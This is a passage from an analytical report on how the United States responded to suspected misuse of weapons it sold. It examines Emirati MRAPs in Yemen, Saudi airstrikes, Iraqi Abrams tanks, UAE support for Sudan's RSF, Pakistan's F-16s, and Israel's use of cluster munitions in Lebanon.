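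State may have accepted this argument and found "no actual transfers" on the grounds that vehicles driven by a supervised militia had never left Emirati possession. Its investigators may instead have found different facts from CNN's. Without a published finding, there is no way to tell.

The law gives the argument some support. Under section 3, a buyer needs consent before it transfers an item to anyone who is not its own "officer, employee, or agent". A militia that takes orders from Emirati officers could perhaps be called an agent of the UAE, in which case the UAE could let it drive Emirati vehicles without consent.

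But the UAE undermined this by calling the brigades Yemeni forces, since that presumably makes them agents of Yemen, which was not the buyer. The coalition was not the buyer either. If its members possessed the vehicles collectively, some of them were not parties to the contract, and the UAE needed American consent to share the vehicles with them. CNN also reported that the agreements treated MRAPs as "proprietary technology", which neither buyer was supposed to let out of its control.

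The claim of Emirati supervision became harder to defend in 2019, when the Giants Brigades joined the separatists against the Yemeni government and a video showed an American-made MaxxPro MRAP in one of their convoys. If the UAE no longer controlled the brigades, it had lost control of the vehicles, which would be a transfer violation. If it still controlled them, forces under its supervision were using American vehicles against a government that the United States supported. That would be difficult to describe as the UAE's legitimate self-defense, so the UAE could be accused of using the vehicles for a forbidden purpose.

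On the public evidence, the UAE probably made unauthorized transfers. The investigators had access to the contracts and visited the country, so they may have known of evidence to the contrary. Officially, the United States decided that the suspected violation had not occurred.

Clearing the UAE did not address the vehicles already in Yemen. A peace agreement between the government and the separatists in November 2019 called for medium and heavy weapons to be moved to camps under coalition supervision, but it did not require the militias to disarm and did not mention the American equipment. According to CNN's sources, the government had asked the UAE to promise to stop arming the separatists but received no promise. On April 25, 2020, the separatists abandoned the agreement and declared self-rule. The Pentagon's approval of the MRAP sale became public 12 days later.

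### Captured vehicles and unlawful strikes

Some American weapons fell into the wrong hands in Yemen without being retransferred. A buyer that loses a vehicle to the enemy in battle has not transferred it. The buyer may have broken its promise to protect the vehicle, but only if its security was worse than the agreement required, so the UAE conceded little when it admitted losing four vehicles. Likewise, Houthi possession of American equipment does not by itself prove that anyone broke a transfer term. If the Houthis took the equipment from a militia that should never have had it, the violation was the earlier handover to the militia. The Houthis' capture of the equipment would make the consequences of that handover graver, which would be a reason to call the violation substantial.

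Coalition airstrikes raise a third issue, which is whether Saudi Arabia used American bombs for purposes that section 4 allows, rather than whether it transferred them to anyone else. These strikes did far more harm than the diverted armored vehicles but received less scrutiny under the arms sales rules. A UN investigative team had published detailed accounts of dozens of coalition airstrikes since 2018, including attacks that killed or injured people at weddings and funerals, hospital patients, and children on buses. It said in 2021 that some of the strikes might amount to war crimes. Yet GAO found that the Pentagon had not reported any indications of unauthorized use to State, and State could not show that it had investigated any.

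Neither department had defined misuse, and officials from both said that harm to civilians would not necessarily count. Under Pentagon policy, embassy officials are to report any sign that a buyer is using American weapons against anything but legitimate military targets, but DSCA officials told GAO that they expected a report only when there was credible information that the buyer had violated the law of war. The American mission that handles most arms sales in Saudi Arabia did not track how Saudi forces used the weapons, and said it generally did not consider past use when it prepared new sales. Officials at the regional military command did not know how embassy officials could get the necessary information.

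Some of the evidence came from the coalition itself. The State Department had helped set up the coalition's investigative body, the Joint Incidents Assessment Team, and American officials attended its press briefings. By March 2021 the team had publicly reported on 48 of 219 investigations and found the coalition responsible for civilian casualties in eight. In two cases it recommended holding officers legally accountable for violating targeting procedures. A targeting error does not automatically breach the end-use terms, but when a buyer's own investigators admit to violations, the State Department has an obvious place to begin an inquiry.

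The Biden administration did eventually restrict its support for Saudi Arabia. In February 2021 the President announced an end to American support for offensive operations in Yemen, and the State Department paused two munitions sales because of concerns about civilian harm. That November it still approved air-to-air missiles for Saudi Arabia, saying they defend against attacks from the air and do not engage ground targets. The department told GAO it had no specific definitions of "offensive" and "defensive" weapons. It also never said that the harm to civilians had broken the terms, even when it paused the sales.

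GAO made four recommendations. By spring 2026 the government had carried out only the first, through State's 2023 process for reports of civilian harm. The Pentagon had agreed to write its own guidance on reporting misuse in Yemen. According to GAO's updates, Pentagon officials said in February 2026 that they were still reviewing their civilian harm guidance, partly to align it with the administration's priorities.

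The third recommendation, for the Pentagon to assess whether its training had reduced civilian harm, also remained open. The last recommendation concerned a 2018 law in which Congress required three certifications about Saudi and Emirati conduct, including efforts to protect civilians. The State Department submitted the first but not the other two. It has since briefed lawmakers on Yemen several times but maintains that the law did not require the certification.

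### Whether the hold was a punishment

The hold on MRAPs was the only material consequence that the UAE is known to have faced from the United States over the transfers. Officials imposed it because of CNN's allegations, and it lasted for months, so a buyer that wanted the vehicles might reasonably feel punished.

The hold inconvenienced the buyer, but it was not a punishment for a violation. The government had not found a violation when it stopped the delivery, and it let the deal proceed once it decided that there had been none.

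The hold on the vehicles also did the UAE little harm. In July 2019 the UAE announced that it would gradually withdraw its troops from Yemen, so it probably needed the vehicles less urgently. In May 2019 the Trump administration had declared an emergency so that it could sell $8.1 billion of other arms to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and other countries without waiting for congressional review. Congress passed three resolutions to block those sales, and Trump vetoed them in July. Because the UAE could still buy other weapons, it had little reason to answer the investigators quickly, and the hold doesn't seem to have made it cooperate much.

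### Iraq's Abrams tanks

The United States responded more firmly in a similar case in Iraq, although the two accounts of how firmly conflict. Over about a decade it had sold Iraq M1 Abrams tanks for the Iraqi Army's use. Iran-backed militias that were fighting the Islamic State obtained as many as nine of them. FDD's Long War Journal's *US Inspector General acknowledges Iran-backed militias obtained Abrams tanks* (2018) includes a photograph from about January 2015 of one such group, the Hezbollah Brigades, transporting an Abrams. Three years later, a Pentagon inspector general acknowledged in a quarterly report that militias had obtained the tanks.

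The militias belonged to the Popular Mobilization Forces, which are part of Iraq's security forces under Iraqi law, according to AFP's *Pro-Iranian militia used US Abrams tanks in Syria* (2018). Iraq could have argued, with more reason than the UAE, that the tanks had never left its possession. But the Pentagon did not accept that the militias were entitled to them. Its spokesman, Eric Pahon, stressed Iraq's obligation to keep American equipment under the control of the "designated end-user", and the State Department pressed Iraq to get the tanks back, according to Air Force Times (2018). It is hard to see why a Yemeni militia could keep Emirati MRAPs if an armed group that was legally part of the buyer's own forces could not keep the tanks.

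Sources disagree about whether Iraq recovered all the tanks. Pahon said in February 2018 that all of them had "recently" gone back to Iraqi forces. The Long War Journal reported that month that they had not, but it relied on the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Lead Inspector General for Operation Inherent Resolve and Operation Pacific Eagle-Philippines* (2018), which covered only the last three months of 2017 and so does not contradict Pahon. But DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* (2018), published on April 30, says that Iraq had recovered seven of the nine tanks and that two were still missing.

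Accounts of the American response also conflict. DFRLab, a research group that studies open sources, wrote that most contractors from General Dynamics, the tank's manufacturer, had reportedly left Iraq in December 2017. It said the US government had suspended the maintenance program until Iraq recovered the missing tanks, and that the program was still on hold in April. Pahon had denied in February that General Dynamics had suspended its support and said the program remained active. The Pentagon should know whether the program was running, but it had a reason to play down a quarrel with an ally. DFRLab may have repeated the December reports without learning that the situation had changed.

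If the maintenance stoppage happened, it was a real punishment and probably an effective one. Iraq owned 140 Abrams, about 60 of which were reportedly out of service after the battle for Mosul, and it could not easily keep the rest running without American contractors. By either account, Iraq recovered most of the missing tanks. American officials had made a specific request that Iraq could meet, but no public evidence suggests that they demanded the return of the MRAPs in Yemen.

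### The UAE's promise about Sudan

A few years after the MRAP case, the UAE again faced accusations of arming a foreign militia, this time the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) in Sudan. The RSF, a paramilitary group, has been at war with Sudan's army since April 2023. In January 2025, the US government determined that the RSF had committed genocide. The UAE has repeatedly denied supporting the group.

In late 2024 Senator Chris Van Hollen and Representative Sara Jacobs introduced resolutions to block a $1.2 billion arms sale to the UAE. In a letter to President Biden published by Van Hollen's office, they said they wanted assurances, not a permanent end to arms sales. The administration agreed to obtain a promise from the UAE not to arm Sudan's Rapid Support Forces and to monitor whether the UAE kept it. The administration also promised lawmakers an assessment of the UAE's credibility by January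 17, 2025, three days before Biden left office, according to Zengerle of Reuters.

That month Van Hollen and Jacobs said in a statement carried by allAfrica that the UAE was supplying weapons to the RSF, directly contradicting its assurances. They cited a briefing from the administration and press reports. The briefing suggests that officials had privately reached the same view, though the lawmakers' account of it is not an official finding.

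Most of the publicly identified weapons were not American. Amnesty International identified Chinese guided bombs and howitzers in Sudan in 2025 and concluded that the UAE had almost certainly re-exported them. Middle East Eye, citing the *Guardian*, reported that the UN Security Council saw documents about British-made small-arms target systems and engines for armored personnel carriers recovered from combat zones. Neither source reports American-made weapons with the RSF. The RSF may have some that nobody has identified, but unless it does, the UAE has not broken an American retransfer term in Sudan and the penalties in section 3 do not apply.

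The UAE would still have broken its commitment to Washington, which is reason enough for a suspension, but neither the executive nor Congress has stopped sales over it. In May 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with billions of dollars of new arms sales to the UAE, skipping the informal review in which senior members of the foreign affairs committees can hold a sale. In a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that this broke with years of practice. Trump pushed the sales through shortly before he visited the UAE, according to Just Security's *Why Lawmakers Want to Block Arms Sales to the United Arab Emirates* (2025). The Jerusalem Post reported that five senators introduced resolutions to block three of the sales. Meeks and Jacobs introduced resolutions in the House.

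Pressure grew after the RSF captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025 and killed large numbers of civilians. At a House hearing that December, members of both parties called for halting arms sales to the UAE until it stopped supporting the RSF (Sudan Tribune, *US lawmakers slam UAE over Sudan war, urge halt to arms sales*, 2025). Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said the month before that "something needs to be done to cut off the weapons", but he did not suspend sales.

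On August 3, 2026, as the RSF threatened another city, El Obeid, 21 senators asked Rubio to stop "certain U.S. arms sales" to the UAE and other outside backers of the war. In their letter (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026), they called the UAE the RSF's main external backer. They cited American intelligence reports of a growing flow of supplies and a Human Rights Watch finding that the UAE had trained hundreds of Colombian mercenaries who fought in and around El Fasher. The senators did not allege that the RSF had American weapons. They treated future sales as leverage and asked for a reply by August 17. On August 6, Van Hollen repeated the call after a classified briefing, according to Sudan Tribune's *US senator calls for halt to UAE arms sales over Sudan war* (2026).

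The administration favored other measures. In September, Trump's adviser Massad Boulos pointed to sanctions and a wider arms embargo on Sudan, according to *US has a “number of tools” to try to end war* (Al-Oraibi, 2026). A wider embargo could restrict the UAE's shipments to Sudan but would not affect what the UAE can buy from the United States.

Ibrahim (2026), in *US Leaders Know UAE Backs Massacres in Sudan*, argues that a promised $1.4 trillion of Emirati investment encourages this restraint. That may well matter, especially now that the UAE is also an important customer for American AI chips. But money can't be the whole explanation, because the United States was already treating the UAE leniently in 2020, when officials justified the MRAP sale by calling the country a key ally.

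On December 2, 2026, the UAE withdrew from the Quad, its group with the United States, Saudi Arabia and Egypt that had worked to end the war in Sudan. It said its role there was solely humanitarian, according to Reuters' *UAE withdraws from Quad grouping set up to end war in Sudan* (2026). In a statement reproduced in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), five Democratic senators responded that they would watch whether the reported aid to the RSF stopped, and called for "concrete and verified steps". They did not repeat the demand to stop arms sales.

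## Reprimanding and continuing to supply: Pakistan's F-16s

In August 2019 a senior State Department official wrote to the head of Pakistan's air force that moving American-made F-16 fighters to bases the United States had not approved was inconsistent with the contract for the jets. Officials had said they found no violation in the Emirati case, but they confirmed one here, though there is no public sign that they suspended anything over it. In December 2025 the Pentagon notified Congress of a $686 million package that would keep the same fleet flying until 2040.

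This case is separate from an earlier dispute over F-16s. In 1990 the United States stopped delivering jets that Pakistan had already paid for, which hurt Pakistan far more than a letter of reprimand could. It did so because of Pakistan's nuclear program, not because Pakistan had misused or mishandled American weapons. The rules about bases date from a new sale in 2006, when members of Congress feared that Pakistan would let China study the jets.

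### The jets withheld in 1990

Pakistan had ordered 111 F-16s by 1990 and received 40 of them, according to *Vector Check*, a RAND Corporation study (Blank, Girven and colleagues, 2018). The Pressler Amendment, which Congress adopted in 1985, allowed American aid and military equipment to go to Pakistan in a given year only if the President certified that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its possessing one. In October 1990 President George H.W. Bush could no longer certify this, and deliveries stopped.

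Of the 71 jets still to come, 28 were finished or nearly finished. The US Air Force stored them and charged Pakistan for the storage. Pakistan had paid $658 million, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Repay Pakistan for Undelivered F-16s* treats as the price of all 28. But Senator Larry Pressler, the amendment's sponsor, told the Senate in *Pakistan and the F-16's* (1995) that Pakistan had paid about $650 million for 17 of the jets and that American taxpayers had paid for the other 11.

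The United States could not legally deliver the jets and found no way to refund the price, so it looked for another buyer. Pressler suggested sending 11 to the Philippines and 17 to Taiwan. In December 1998 New Zealand announced that it would lease all 28, and later that month the United States settled with Pakistan. In the end, no other country took the jets.

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1998) lists the settlement terms. Pakistan gave up its remaining claim of $463.7 million in return for $324.6 million from a Treasury fund for legal settlements, a Pentagon refund of about $2.3 million, and a promise of up to $140 million in goods, including about $60 million of wheat. Including the $157 million Washington had already repaid, cash payments covered about 74% of Pakistan's $658 million, or 95% if it also received all the goods, before allowing for eight years of inflation.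 In 2002 the United States assigned the jets to its own air force and navy to play the enemy in training, and it later gave 14 of them to Pakistan as surplus.

The Pressler Amendment cutoff punished Pakistan, but it did not depend on anything Pakistan had done with the 40 F-16s it already had. A President who said nothing could continue supplying arms under section 3 of the AECA, but not under the Pressler Amendment.

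The United States applied even the stricter rule leniently while Pakistan was a useful ally. In his own analysis, Pressler accuses Pakistan of breaking its nuclear assurances from 1981 onward, yet the United States stopped issuing the certificates only in 1990, shortly after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan and it no longer needed Pakistan's help against them.

### The security plan of 2006

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush waived the old prohibitions. On June 28, 2006, the Pentagon notified Congress of a possible sale worth up to $5.1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan-U.S. Relations* (2006). The proposed sale included up to 36 new F-16s, upgrades for older ones and 500 advanced air-to-air missiles. Pakistan ordered 18 of the new jets and took an option on 18 more. *Delivery of new F-16s to Pakistan shows deepening relations*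 (Daniel and Miles, 2010) reported that the first three were due to arrive on June 26, 2010.

Many lawmakers worried that the technology might reach other countries. In the record of a July 2006 hearing, the House Committee on International Relations' *Proposed Sale of F-16 Aircraft and Weapons Systems to Pakistan* (2006), Gary Ackerman pointed out that Pakistan was developing a fighter jointly with China. Brad Sherman warned that hundreds of Pakistani engineers and pilots would know the jets intimately and could take drawings to Chinese agents. Tom Lantos recalled A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose network had sold nuclear technology to North Korea and Iran.

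John Hillen, the Assistant Secretary of State responsible for arms sales, answered with an unusually detailed public description of the safeguards:

- American security specialists would survey each base where Pakistan meant to keep F-16s, to work out what protection it needed and how many Americans should be there to monitor it.
- Pakistan would receive no aircraft, equipment or munitions until it had fully complied with the plan.
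- There would be an inventory twice a year of all F-16 aircraft, equipment, munitions and technical data, so that a missing missile or manual would come to light within months. (A summary of the hearing by the Federation of American Scientists' *Lawmakers Scold Administration Over F-16 Sale to Pakistan* gives the interval as a year.)
- The jets would stay in restricted areas, apart from aircraft and weapons of other origin. Technicians who came to work on a Chinese plane would then have no reason to be near an F-16.
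- Only air force personnel with prior approval would have routine access, and never alone. This "two-man rule" makes it harder for a single person to photograph or steal something. Pakistan would apply the rule itself, and American monitors would make random checks.
- Pakistani air force staff would do all maintenance on the jets, without contractors or foreigners, and would only swap complete units in and out. They would therefore have no reason to open up the sensitive electronics.
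- Maintenance and the storage of spare parts would take place in dedicated facilities, where monitors could keep track of them.
- Pakistan would need American approval before flying the jets outside the country or using them in exercises and operations with other nations. Without that rule, Chinese pilots could learn a good deal about an F-16 by flying against it.

Hillen said the plan greatly exceeded the US Air Force's standards for protecting its own F-16s. Lantos and the committee's chairman, Henry Hyde, still found it inadequate, and Hyde complained that basic matters were undecided. For instance, the State Department could not yet estimate how many Americans the monitoring would require. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice later told Congress that Pakistan would have to give written security assurances. Boese reported in *Pakistan, Saudi Arabia Cleared for U.S. Arms Buys* that lawmakers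 were at least as angry that the administration had skipped the customary 20-day consultation before the formal notice, but that they let the sale proceed.

Withholding delivery until Pakistan complied was the plan's strongest safeguard, but it gave the United States less leverage with each jet that arrived. Once the jets were in Pakistan, the United States depended on access to the bases and on Pakistan keeping the jets at bases that American specialists had surveyed.

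In written questions after the hearing, Hyde also said that State had long known of information about Pakistan that bore on the sale but had failed to make a report that the AECA required, and he asked why. State gave only classified answers, so it is unclear what the information was or whether State ever reported it.

### The Harpoon allegation

Three years later, while Pakistan was waiting for its new F-16s, American officials accused it of tampering with some of the 165 Harpoon anti-ship missiles that the Reagan administration had delivered between 1985 and 1988. In late August 2009 the *New York Times* reported that Pakistan had modified the missiles to strike targets on land, which would make them a new threat to India. The officials also alleged that Pakistan had secretly tested the new capability in April, Time reported. The United States had protested privately to Prime Minister Yousuf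 Raza Gilani in June, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

Pakistan "categorically rejected" the charge and said it had built the new missiles itself. This was possible, since Pakistan had a missile industry, but it would have had reason to say the same if the allegation were true. A State Department spokesman said Pakistan had agreed in principle to mutual inspections, according to Rediff's *Pak agrees to joint missile inspection with US* (2009).

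Rediff's *Harpoon issue gets notified in US Congress* (2009) reported that State also told Congress about what it called potential violations. State did so while Pakistan was still denying the allegation and before any inspection had settled it, which is how section 3(c) is supposed to work. State officials now typically wait for confirmation before reporting.

The Harpoon case remains a suspected violation because neither government has publicly announced a result, and there is no sign of a penalty. The case did not stop the F-16 sale, and the first new jets were ready for delivery ten months after the story broke.

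### Whether Pakistan could use the F-16s against India

On February 14, 2019, a suicide bomber from Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, killed dozens of Indian security personnel in Kashmir. On February 26 India bombed what it said was one of the group's training camps, at Balakot in Pakistan. Pakistan retaliated by air the next day. India then displayed fragments of an AMRAAM, an American medium-range air-to-air missile, as proof that Pakistan had sent F-16s. It also claimed to have shot down one of the F-16s, which Pakistan denied.

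On the public evidence, Pakistan's use of F-16s in that battle was probably not a breach in itself, though many Indian accounts treat it as one. NDTV's *US Rebuked Pakistan For F-16 Misuse Months After Dogfight With India* (2019), for example, states as fact that Pakistan violated the terms of the sale by retaliating with the jets.

The AECA permits the use of American weapons for legitimate self-defense, and Hillen told the House committee in 2006 that the sale supported Pakistan's "legitimate self-defense needs". He gave the committee the contract's clause on use, a standard one that rules out unauthorized purposes but does not mention India. The contents of the sale also suggest that Pakistan was allowed to use the jets against India. Pakistan had no use for 500 air-to-air missiles against al-Qaeda or the Taliban, who had no aircraft. The Pentagon also assured Congress that the sale would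 not significantly reduce India's military advantage, which would have been pointless if Pakistan could not use the jets against India.

A classified side agreement could still contain a restriction. Hillen answered the committee's questions about nuclear use of the jets in classified form, so some understandings with Pakistan are presumably secret. If an F-16 crossed into Indian airspace without American approval, Pakistan broke the separate rule on flights outside Pakistan, even if it was defending itself. The fragments India displayed don't prove that one crossed, because a pilot can fire an AMRAAM from his own side of the line at an aircraft many miles beyond it.

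Washington would also have found it hard to rule on whether the battle was self-defense. Pakistan could say that India had bombed its territory the day before, and India could reply that it had struck terrorists whom Pakistan sheltered. The United States would have had to take a side between two nuclear-armed countries to find that Pakistan had misused the jets.

### The letter of August 2019

In March 2019 a State Department spokeswoman acknowledged the Indian reports, according to The Quint, an Indian news site. In August Andrea Thompson, the Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, wrote to Air Chief Marshal Mujahid Anwar Khan, the head of Pakistan's air force. *US News* revealed the letter that December, and the public knows of its contents only through that story and the Indian reports that followed.

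Thompson confirmed that Pakistan had "relocated, maintained and operated" the jets and their missiles at forward bases that the United States had not approved (Singh, 2019, *USA Reprimands Pakistan for Misusing F-16 Fighter Aircraft*). She noted Pakistan's explanation that it had done so for national defense, but called the moves "concerning and inconsistent" with the F-16 contract and warned that they could expose sensitive technology to third parties. She did not mention the battle with India, but a source told *US News* that her letter was a direct response to American concerns about the use of the jets over Kashmir in February.

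Objecting to the bases let Thompson reprimand Pakistan without judging whether it had been entitled to fight. Her complaint was substantive because most of the 2006 safeguards apply to particular places. A base that American specialists have never surveyed may have no restricted area or dedicated workshop, and it may house Chinese aircraft. By moving a jet to such a base, Pakistan may have removed most of the jet's protections at once.

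In Pakistan's defense, air forces commonly spread their aircraft over more bases when they expect an attack, so that the enemy can't destroy them all on the ground. A buyer that fears for its air force will probably break a rule against dispersing its aircraft. The United States could have anticipated the problem by surveying some reserve bases beforehand.

Pakistan had less of an excuse for another problem in the letter. Thompson wrote that it had last allowed the American defense office in the country to assess security weaknesses at its bases four years earlier, which suggests that the refusals began well before the crisis with India. The 2006 plan relied heavily on American access to the bases. Americans still had some oversight of the jets in those years. In July 2019, DSCA announced a possible $125 million sale to continue the work of a team of American contractors who monitored the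 F-16s in Pakistan. But monitoring the jets is different from testing whether an intruder could get into the base.

The State Department refused to comment when the letter became public, as did Pakistan's embassy.

### A matching case in GAO's audit

GAO's 2025 audit describes an unnamed country that moved fighter jets to unapproved bases and received a letter from State, which classed the move as a security violation. The country is very likely Pakistan, although this is an inference based on how closely the two cases match. The audit covers incidents that officials identified, investigated or reported from January 2019 on, and it is unlikely that a second country received such a letter in those years.

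The F-16 case may also be the security violation that State judged not to be substantial and mentioned to Congress in an informal briefing. GAO does not say so, but the match is plausible because State gave GAO documents on only one confirmed security violation.

If both inferences are right, State decided that parking front-line fighters and their missiles at unapproved bases, after four years without a security assessment, was not a substantial violation. That judgment meant that section 3 did not require a report to Congress, and it ruled out a formal determination by the executive. It is hard to say whether the judgment was reasonable without knowing how long the jets stayed at the bases and who else was there. If nobody unauthorized got near the jets, the violation might have had no grave consequences. But State could hardly be sure that nobody had, because it had not been allowed to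 assess the bases.

### American support after the letter

In September 2022 the Biden administration notified Congress of a possible $450 million sale of maintenance and support for Pakistan's F-16s, with no new weapons or capabilities. In February 2025 Reuters reported that the Trump administration had exempted $397 million from its freeze on foreign aid for an American-backed program to monitor the jets. According to Reuters, the program was meant to ensure that Pakistan used the jets for counterterrorism and not against India. That purpose suggests that some officials see a restriction that does not appear in the public contract terms, and it is the best evidence against the view that Pakistan was free to use the jets in 2019.

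India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025. The United States has not publicly found that Pakistan used F-16s in that fighting, or that using them would have broken the end-use terms.

The largest support package since the letter came seven months later. The Pentagon's notice of December 4, 2025, published in the Congressional Record as *Transmittal No. 22–08* (2025), covers $686 million of equipment and services. Only $37 million is for major equipment, mainly 92 sets of Link-16, a secure system that lets aircraft and ground stations exchange data during combat. The rest includes encryption devices, new avionics, spare parts, a simulator and training. The package would extend the life of the fleet through 2040 and address safety problems.

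The notice justifies the sale on the grounds that Pakistani forces need to work with American forces against terrorism, and does not mention the events of 2019. It records a determination that Pakistan can protect the technology to "substantially the same degree" as the United States. Such notices routinely include that sentence, so it is weak evidence that anyone had checked the bases. The notice also says that the sale would not require additional American personnel in Pakistan.

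### Whether the reprimand worked

The case for the letter is that a private warning got Pakistan to restore access and keep its jets at approved bases, without a public quarrel that would have pushed it toward China. If so, the later packages were a reasonable response to better behavior. The 2025 funding for monitoring fits this account, as does the lack of later public complaints about bases.

But there is no public evidence to confirm it. Neither government has announced that Pakistan moved the jets back, that it reopened its bases to security assessments, or that the United States made further support depend on either. American monitors were already working before the letter, so their presence in 2025 doesn't show that access improved. The lack of further public complaints is weak evidence too, because the first became public only through a leak.

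The better-supported reading is that supply continued regardless. The official reasons for the 2025 package are about counterterrorism and flight safety, not Pakistan's record as a custodian. The three-year gap between the letter and the 2022 package is weak evidence of a quiet suspension, because nobody has publicly linked it to the letter, and Blank and colleagues found that American aid to Pakistan had already been falling sharply since 2010. If punishment means a material penalty imposed because of the violation, Pakistan was not punished.

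The United States had respectable reasons for restraint. Hillen had argued in 2006 that selling to Pakistan gave the United States "access and influence" there, and that China would gain both if the sale failed. China had historically supplied about 40% of Pakistan's arms, more than the United States had, and usually with few conditions. If Washington had ended its support for the F-16s because of the unapproved bases, it would probably have lost whatever access it had to the approved ones. Many Pakistanis also remembered 1990 as proof that the United States drops its allies when it no longer needs them, so they might have seen a new cutoff as another betrayal rather than a penalty for breaking a rule.

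Those arguments are stronger against a complete cutoff than against a smaller penalty. The AECA would not have imposed a smaller penalty automatically, because even a formal determination of a security violation ends only credits and loan guarantees, and Pakistan is to pay for the 2025 package with its own money. But the executive can withhold any sale on its own authority, and Pakistan needs American parts to keep its F-16s in service. Hillen himself told the committee that Iran could not use the American jets it had bought before its revolution because it could no longer get spares. In 2006 the United States refused to deliver anything until Pakistan met the security plan in full, but the December 2025 notice contains no such condition.

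## Suspending particular weapons: Israel from 1978 to 2026

The United States reprimanded Pakistan and kept supplying it. It has occasionally gone further with Israel, withholding one kind of weapon while continuing its other military support. The longest suspension, of cluster munitions, lasted from July 1982 until late 1988. The latest, of 2,000-pound bombs, lasted almost nine months and ended in January 2025. By September 2026 the Trump administration was planning to sell Israel 40,000 bombs of that size.

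The cases span six presidents, and three of them concern the same weapon in the same country, cluster munitions in Lebanon. None led to a formal determination under section 3 of the AECA. (Israel's sales of military technology to China were a separate dispute and drew a different kind of response.)

| Israeli operation | What the US government concluded about the end-use terms | What it withheld |
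|---|---|---|
| Entebbe rescue, 1976 | No violation | Nothing |
| Invasion of southern Lebanon, 1978 | A violation "may" have occurred, though a spokesman said it had | Nothing |
| Operations in Lebanon, 1979 | A violation "may" have occurred | Nothing |
| Raid on the Osirak reactor, 1981 | A violation "may" have occurred | 16 fighters, for up to ten weeks |
| Invasion of Lebanon, 1982 | A violation "may" have occurred | Cluster munitions, for six years |
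| Raid on Tunis, 1985 | No violation | Nothing |
| War in Lebanon, 2006 | Preliminary finding of a violation | Nothing, as far as is known |
| War in Gaza, from 2023 | Israel's assurances were credible, despite "serious concerns" | One shipment of bombs, over a planned attack |

### Self-defense at Entebbe and Tunis

In July 1976 Israeli commandos flew to Entebbe, in Uganda, to free hostages from a hijacked airliner. On July 14 the State Department declared that Israel's use of American equipment had complied with the two countries' 1952 agreement.

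On October 1, 1985, Israel used American-supplied aircraft to bomb the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in Tunisia. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Reagan administration called the raid "understandable as an expression of self-defense" but said that the bombing "cannot be condoned". Officials can therefore disapprove of an attack and still hold that the buyer kept its terms. The raid was harder to justify as self-defense than a hostage rescue, which fits almost any definition of the term, because Israel bombed an organization's offices in a country that had not attacked it. That fits only a broad definition, but no law or agreement required a narrower one.

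### A violation admitted in public, 1978

Israel invaded southern Lebanon in March 1978. On March 20, American journalists reported that its planes had dropped American cluster bombs on a Palestinian camp south of Tyre. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters dozens or hundreds of small bomblets over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to explode on landing and can kill people long afterwards.

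Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote to the Speaker of the House on April 5 that a violation may have occurred. State Department spokesman Charles Shapiro went further, saying that the United States had confirmed the use of the bombs and that Israel had violated the restrictions on them, according to The Press' *Israelis used outlawed bombs* (1978). Israel said it had used them only against military targets.

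Shapiro's statement makes this a confirmed violation, one of very few that American officials have announced themselves. The statement had no legal effect, and he added that arms supplies would continue. One official estimated that Israel had at least $4 billion of American arms on the way. Vance recommended no further action because peace negotiations were under way and Israel had promised to withdraw from Lebanon. Neither reason concerned Israel's future use of cluster bombs, and the State Department relied on talks with the Israeli government to address that.

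The Carter administration notified Congress of another possible violation in Lebanon on August 7, 1979, and again suspended nothing.

### The fighters held after Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq. Israel called the raid self-defense because it believed Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. Three days later, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Congress that the raid may have been a substantial violation of the 1952 agreement. President Reagan suspended delivery of four F-16s while his administration reviewed the facts. The suspension later covered ten more F-16s and two F-15s.

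Reagan lifted the suspension on August 17, and Israel received all 16 aircraft. He never determined whether the raid had broken the agreement.

Later investigations took much longer, but Reagan could act within three days because the aircraft were nearly due for delivery and he did not have to prove anything first. However, a ten-week delay does little harm to an air force, and the raid may not have been the only reason for it. The Associated Press report *Defense secretary confirms U.S. has paused a bomb shipment to Israel* (Miller and Madhani, 2024) connects the delay with escalating violence in the Middle East and does not mention the reactor.

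### Cluster munitions in Beirut, 1982

In June 1982 Israel invaded Lebanon again and besieged the PLO in Beirut. Reports soon followed that it was using American cluster munitions in populated areas.

The 1952 agreement limits the purposes for which Israel may use any American weapon, so the invasion itself could have been a violation if it was not self-defense. Israel had also accepted stricter limits on cluster munitions. The two governments kept the text of those limits secret, but The Christian Science Monitor's *US scholar documents widespread Beirut cluster bombing* reported that Israel had agreed in 1976 to use the munitions only against military targets and only against organized Arab armies. Under the second condition, Israel could not use them on a guerrilla base, even if the base was a legitimate military target.

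The most detailed public evidence came from Franklin Lamb, a lawyer and economist who had worked for the House Judiciary Committee. He visited Lebanon that July and August, documented damage and casualties in 18 areas, including 14 places in west Beirut, and collected 75 affidavits from medical staff at 19 hospitals and clinics. He also identified four types of American-made cluster munition and brought parts home. By his account, roughly 75% or more of the people the weapons injured were children, elderly people or others known to be civilians.

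Lamb's fragments and the number of sites are good evidence that Israel used the weapons widely in a city. His casualty figure is weaker evidence of what Israel was aiming at, because unexploded bomblets kept injuring people after the attacks. Lamb heard of many children who were attracted to the bomblets, and of some who had learned to pick them up and throw them over a wall.

Israel did not deny using cluster munitions. According to an Israeli radio report carried by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, Israel told Washington in its formal reply that it had committed no violation, because Syria's entry had turned the fighting into a full-scale war and Israel had used the weapons defensively and against military targets. Nachman Shai, a spokesman for the Israeli embassy, conceded that some had fallen in civilian areas but said the PLO had put its heavy weapons there. He also argued that the PLO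 was now so large and well armed that it was "very much a regular army".

Israel needed that last argument because Syria's entry could justify using cluster munitions on Syrian units but did not make the PLO an organized Arab army. The PLO had artillery and anti-aircraft batteries, so the claim was not absurd, but an exception for any well-armed militia would leave little of the 1976 promise. Clement Zablocki, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, went beyond the complaint about cluster munitions and said that Israel had violated American law by using American weapons in the invasion.

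### The suspension of 1982 to 1988

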